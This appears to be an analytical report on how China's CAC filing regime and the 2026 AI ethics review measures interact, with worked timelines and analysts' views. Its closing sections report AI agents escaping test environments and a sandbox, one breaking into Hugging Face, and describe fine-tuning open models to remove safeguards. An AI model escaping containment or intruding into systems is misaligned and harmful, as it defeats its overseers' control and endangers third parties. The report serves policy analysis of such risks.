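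Geopolitechs says that companies must submit proof of ethics review, and it describes a dual-track model of "algorithm filing + ethical evaluation". Its own translation of the Measures contains neither requirement. Some CAC offices may well ask for a committee's decision, and a company that has one would be wise to keep it ready. But Geopolitechs's claim is not good evidence that every filing includes a check of the ethics review.

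Having an ethics review system is also different from passing a review. A company can have a well-run committee that never saw the project in question, or saw it and made a poor decision. Article 7 requires the system. An expert panel examines the review of a particular project, and nothing in the Guangzhou guide suggests that the CAC does the same.

The CAC's enforcement priorities weakly support the same conclusion. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists some targets of the first phase of the campaign, including missing filings, weak security review, unsafe training data and poor labelling of AI-generated content, but not ethics review.

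A CAC filing probably meets the condition on a lenient reading, which only needs the CAC's rules to require an ethics review system. A strict reading needs someone to check the ethics of the specific project, and the published documents do not show that a filing meets the condition in that sense. The CAC co-issued the 2026 text, and the three fields in Article 26 fall under the CAC, so the drafters may have considered the condition already met there. This supports the lenient reading. SESEC also understands the exemption as a way to reduce administrative burdens, a purpose that a strict reading would largely defeat. But if every filing in these fields qualified automatically, the drafters could have left the condition out.

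Article 26 includes registration among the filings that can replace expert re-review, but the case for this is weakest for registration. Registration does not require a safety assessment report, and the ethics committee of the underlying model's developer will not have reviewed the new app.

### What remains, and when

The waiver removes only the expert panel. The ethics committee still has to review the project before it begins. The project also remains listed, so the six-monthly follow-ups, the entry on the national platform and the annual report should all still be required.

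Neither text states who decides whether the waiver applies. The committee probably will, since it already decides whether a project is on the list. A company's own committee could then rule that the company's project needs no outside review. The company bears the risk of a mistake, because running a listed project without a required re-review is a violation. A cautious company would ask the provincial authority to confirm the waiver in writing.

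Expert re-review comes before development, but a provider needs a working model before it can apply for a generative AI filing. The application uses a "go-live filing form" (上线备案表), and the provider has to supply test accounts. If the waiver of re-review required a completed filing, it would come too late for any new product and could only help with later work on a service that already had a filing number.

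The wording of Article 26 supports a more practical reading, under which a developer can skip the panel because it will have to file later. The article refers to activities in fields where filing and similar measures are in force, and does not mention an organisation that has already obtained a filing number. This reading makes the waiver usable, but a developer that trains a model and then decides to keep it for internal use will never file, and no outside body will have examined the project. Article 26 does not require the developer to apply for the re-review it skipped, although a committee could reasonably insist on it.

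The medical examples from 2023 do not have this problem, because approval comes before the trial. A CAC filing comes after a chatbot has been built, so it can block the chatbot's public release but not its development.

### Three examples

The following counts use calendar days from the day the ethics committee accepts the application. They assume that the committee and the panel each take their full 30 days, nobody asks for revisions and the organisation sends its papers on without delay. How the rules apply to each case is an inference from their wording.

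Suppose a company wants to train a general chatbot and open it to everyone in China. The committee decides that the chatbot could mobilise opinion and guide social consciousness, so the project is on the list for expert re-review. The committee finishes its own review on day 30. With the waiver, work can begin then instead of waiting for the expert panel's reply on day 60.

If development takes 180 days, the model is ready on day 210 instead of day 240, and the first six-monthly follow-up is due at about the same time. The company then needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls a "dual filing" requirement. Thirty working days for the algorithm filing are about 42 calendar days without public holidays, so it could end around day 252. The Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for the generative AI filing, and several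 rounds of changes could take longer than the 30 days the waiver saved.

The time saved is therefore modest for a product that takes most of a year to build. Companies may care more about not having to show an unreleased design to outside experts, or avoiding a panel that could reject it.

Suppose a university team trains a model to study how persuasive political messages spread. The model can write such messages in large numbers, but only the team will use it. The Generative AI Measures exclude it because the public has no access, so no generative AI filing can replace expert re-review. If the committee puts the project on the list, the team waits until day 60.

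The laboratory therefore gets more outside scrutiny before it starts than the company with the public chatbot, even though far fewer people will use the laboratory's model. The company will have to file its product with the CAC later, which the laboratory will never have to do. If the laboratory's model could only correct grammar, it would probably not be on the list, and the team could start by day 30, or sooner if the simplified procedure applied.

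If the university later opened the persuasive model to the public, it would have to file like any other provider. The wider access could also count as a major change in risk, which would require another committee review and, unless the waiver now applied, another expert re-review. Together, the two reviews could take up to 60 more days.

If a hospital develops software that changes patients' insulin doses without waiting for a doctor, the software fits the item on highly autonomous decisions in settings with health risks. It does not generate content for the public or steer public opinion, so a CAC filing is unlikely to apply, and the hospital should expect the full 60 days.

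Another exemption may apply if the drug regulator has to approve a clinical trial of the software and an ethics review is a condition of that approval, a situation similar to Han Kun's examples from 2023. The panel's review might then not be needed, leaving 30 days for the committee plus however long the regulator takes. The health authorities' own rules on medical research ethics may also change the procedure. 顾 and colleagues expect those rules to apply alongside the general ones and possibly to take priority.

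Whether software needs expert re-review also depends on how much it decides. Cisema, a consultancy, points out that not every health-related AI tool falls on the re-review list. A program that suggests a dose and leaves the decision to a doctor has less autonomy and might need only the committee's review, which would end by day 30.

Now suppose the hospital adds a public chatbot that answers questions about diabetes. The chatbot probably needs a CAC filing, and the hospital might want to use that filing to skip the panel for the whole project. Article 26 does not expressly require the filing to cover the same risk that put the project on the list. But the CAC would be testing the chatbot's answers, so the filing would be no evidence that the insulin software gives a patient the right dose. It would be sensible for the hospital to treat them as two projects and send the insulin software to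 the panel.

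## What analysts have made of the two regimes

### What ethics review adds to filing

In late 2023, Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that ethics review begins while an AI system is still being planned. Few other Chinese regulations required a review during research and development, it wrote, and the new review system might become an important tool for AI safety. Concordia AI also wrote that the rules were detailed enough to help officials enforce them, and that the re-review item on highly autonomous decisions could cover a broad range of AI. But it said the review system's significance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

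Concordia AI's view had changed little by April 2026. In its newsletter, it called the changes between the draft and final 2026 AI Ethics Measures minor and expected the Measures' impact to depend on the details of implementation. That was reasonable for rules only a few weeks old, but the 2023 Ethics Measures had already covered AI for more than two years, and the newsletter did not mention any project that the earlier rules had changed or stopped.

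Geopolitechs goes further, claiming that Chinese AI regulation is expanding from content and security to wider social harms, including the treatment of workers. Its example is mandatory "algorithm auditing" and human override for ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. The articles in its own translation make both subjects part of the committee's criteria, but they don't require audits or name any industry. The committee could still question the developers of a delivery app's dispatch system about couriers before they build it.

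CSET's summary describes the purpose of the draft more bluntly, saying that committees confirm a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The CAC already deals with the second concern, so ethics review of a public chatbot partly covers what the CAC will test later. The review adds more for systems that never need a CAC filing, such as software that sets insulin doses or a model that stays inside a laboratory.

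### Whether the reviews have substance

Zhao Jingwu (2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University, gives the most sceptical account. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, he argues that ethics reviews in China often become hollow formalities because the function of an AI ethics review is unclear, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. The review also rests on social norms that are not legally binding, and a committee's judgement of whether an innovation is reasonable only weakly constrains the developer.

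Zhao would require review committees only in sensitive research fields. Reviews would concentrate on new ways of applying AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. The authorities would use the results alongside safety risk assessments when deciding what measures to take. A committee's concern that a chatbot made lonely users dependent could then lead to restrictions on the product, even if its answers had passed every content test.

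The 2026 AI Ethics Measures took up little of this. The final text dropped the draft's softer wording on who needs a committee, and no article provides for sending a committee's opinion to the CAC. The Measures do more to address the vague procedure. Small companies can now turn to a service centre, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute and MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), are planning supporting standards. Concordia AI expects this work to fill in much of the operational detail.

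Procedural standards can specify who should sit on a committee and what documents it needs. Zhao's complaint about vague criteria is harder to resolve, because someone has to decide how much bias is too much, or how well a developer must be able to explain a model. In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan said that ethics principles lack concrete measures, which suggests this problem remains.

The service centres could make reviews more consistent, since one centre would review projects from many companies. But they are commissioned by the organisations whose projects they judge, so a centre that often rejects projects may lose clients to a more lenient one. If CAICT opens a centre, it could review projects under standards it helped to write.

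Outsiders can follow the CAC's work more easily than the ethics committees' because the CAC regularly publishes how many services have completed filing. Under Article 30 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, MOST and other departments must share ethics review registration information with one another, but they are not required to publish it. MIIT planned at least three expert re-reviews per province in the pilot, but that minimum does not show how many projects the panels turned down. According to Xinhua's report of 9 May, the pilot's tasks include improving reporting on reviews and turning the experience into technical standards. The results could therefore provide firmer evidence, depending on what MIIT and the provinces release.

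The available evidence of enforcement concerns rules other than those on ethics review. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, and attributes this to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. The CAC's spring campaign also targeted unfiled services and poor labelling. A company would probably prioritise filing and labelling over its ethics committee in its compliance budget.

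### Whether filing is a licence

Analysts have also disagreed about how closely filing resembles licensing. Bit Wise contrasts the views of two leading scholars. Angela Huyue Zhang relied on lawyers' observations that many AI firms merely registered their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

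Bit Wise's interviews largely support Sheehan on generative AI, while Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing. The CAC also seems to keep overseeing services after launch, staying in contact with providers much as it does with online platforms.

The CAC may have less time for each model than it did when Bit Wise spoke to the lawyers in 2024. One lawyer said the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering a thorough procedure only for high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. At the time 190 models had completed filing, and by the end of October 2026 the total was more than six times as high. Faster processing could mean that officials have become more efficient or that they look less closely, and the totals don't show which.

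Leading Chinese AI companies have published too few safety results to settle the matter. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety evaluation to only 31 models, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

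The companies may have tested these models privately, and any provider that completed a generative AI filing had to give the CAC a safety assessment. SemiAnalysis therefore measured how much companies disclose, not how much they test. But outside researchers can't judge the quality of assessments that only the CAC has seen.

### Which regulator leads

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan argued that the CAC's lead in AI regulation could weaken as the rules moved beyond online content. Its lead has since weakened in research and development. MIIT is listed first among the bodies that issued the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, interprets them together with other departments, and ran the provincial pilot. MIIT is also active in standards. Its vice minister, Xin Guobin, said at a press conference in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI (Xinhua,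 *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

Sheehan's argument fits the CAC's own work less well, because the CAC also regulates more than content. In April 2026 it and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions. Concordia AI summarised them in the same newsletter as the ethics measures. The rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers must take steps to help if a user appears suicidal, and may not offer virtual partners to minors. In May the CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with much more autonomy than an ordinary chatbot.

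The two regimes' responsibilities now overlap. In May, Xinhua cited emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as reasons for MIIT's ethics pilot, and the companion rules also address emotional dependence. A companion app's developer may have to explain to its ethics committee how it will prevent dependence, and then show the CAC that the finished service follows the companion rules.

The waiver of expert re-review favours the CAC, because a filing can replace the expert panel's review but a favourable panel opinion does not exempt anyone from filing. MIIT has taken the lead on the ethics of AI research, while the CAC keeps its strongest power, control over public release.

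### One system or two

Geopolitechs describes a dual-track model in which filing and ethics review are parts of a single access system. It compares ethics review to administrative approval, and the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines. It also describes a balance between companies, whose own committees do most of the review work, and the state, which keeps final supervision.

This account fits a listed project with an expert panel fairly well, but it is less convincing for products that face both procedures. The waiver applies in the CAC's own fields, so there may be no expert panel in the cases where the two procedures are supposed to run side by side.

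If the authorities apply the waiver strictly, more projects will go to a panel and Geopolitechs's description will be more accurate. If they apply it generously, the arrangement will be closer to a division of labour, in which MIIT's rules govern research and the CAC checks what reaches the public. Generous application seems more likely, since the drafters deliberately added filing and registration to the waiver. Zhao's proposal would connect the procedures more closely than either version of the waiver. He wants the authorities to review the ethics result and the safety assessment together, whereas the waiver lets one procedure replace part of the other.

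Other texts have linked ethics and safety more closely but left the procedures separate. In October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) reports that the article commits the government to improving AI ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on general state support, so it adds no joint review that a company would have to pass.

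A comprehensive AI law could go further, and by April 2026 three groups of legal scholars had proposed one. Nanjing University's draft, which Concordia AI also summarised, would put systems capable of social mobilisation or automated decision-making into a common high-risk category. The current rules deal with those capacities partly through CAC filing and partly through the re-review list. But the draft leaves the details to later regulations, so ministries could still run separate procedures under it. Two state media articles in April argued against a unified law for now, one of them because conditions were "not ripe".

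The State Council, China's cabinet, may act sooner. On 29 June 2026 a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on science and technology ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on model releases. Such controls could combine ethics opinions and technical tests in one decision, although the call does not specify which body would make it.

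### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Much of the international debate on AI safety concerns the danger that an advanced system will escape effective human control or that someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. The filing tests initially focused on other risks. According to Concordia AI, the October 2023 draft of the test standard listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist core values, discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, violations of other people's rights, and requirements for particular types of service. Concordia AI observed that regulators could later use the same kind of testing for more advanced dangers.

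Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) found that the first national AI security standards, including the one on which the filing assessment is based, still concentrated on current harms when they became final. Bit Wise's interviews suggested that the CAC's own tests had the same focus. But Bit Wise also suggested that the procedure could be used against more dangerous capabilities, because regulators can already test a model before launch and hold it back.

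Testing technique is probably not the main obstacle. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) describes a CAICT report that found Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use overlapping methods but cover different topics. Foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT had also tested 15 open-source coding models for problems including malware generation, and warned that such models could enable widespread autonomous cyberattacks. If CAICT writes ethics standards or runs a review centre, it could use some of this work there.

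Two observers who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 reported different impressions in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content, and his contacts close to the regulators defined safety in those terms. He found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. He also found that AI companies generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

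If Graylin is right about the companies, what the official tests cover matters a great deal. A developer that does little safety work beyond what the government requires will probably not test for biological misuse unless a regulator asks for it.

Paul Triolo thought official attitudes were beginning to change. He pointed to President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety and to a growing network of institutes that evaluate advanced models, of which the Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the most capable. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically influenced regulatory approval. The CAC gets such access through the generative AI filing.

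Official documents support Triolo's view of the direction of change. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework did not rule out that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version followed a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer also found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new standards roadmap. Under the May 2026 guidelines on agents, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

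TC260, the standards committee that drafted the 2023 test criteria, could bring these concerns into the filing tests. It has since published a 90-page report on agents, which maps 11 threats, proposes eight new standards, and includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. Concordia AI, which has joined the committee's AI safety working group, summarised the report in its April newsletter. The CAC could not expect every provider to meet new standards on agents until they were linked to the filing procedure.

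As written, the ethics review rules come closer to addressing loss of control than the filing rules do, because their criteria include human intervention and emergency plans. They are weaker on misuse, since applicants have to assess only the uses they expect. A committee inside the company that wants to build the system may make the first judgement on both dangers.

A check that applies only when a service opens to the public can come too late to prevent an escape during development, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why that matters. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. An ethics committee could insist on containment plans before training starts, as Concordia AI's 2023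 argument implies, provided its members know enough to judge them.

The CAC tests a provider's service, but anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Concordia AI's 2023 newsletter described an experiment in which researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tuned several such models on 100 harmful examples. About an hour on a single graphics processor was enough to bypass the safeguards, and the models remained largely useful for other tasks. A filing therefore shows that the provider's own version satisfied the CAC, but it is little evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.
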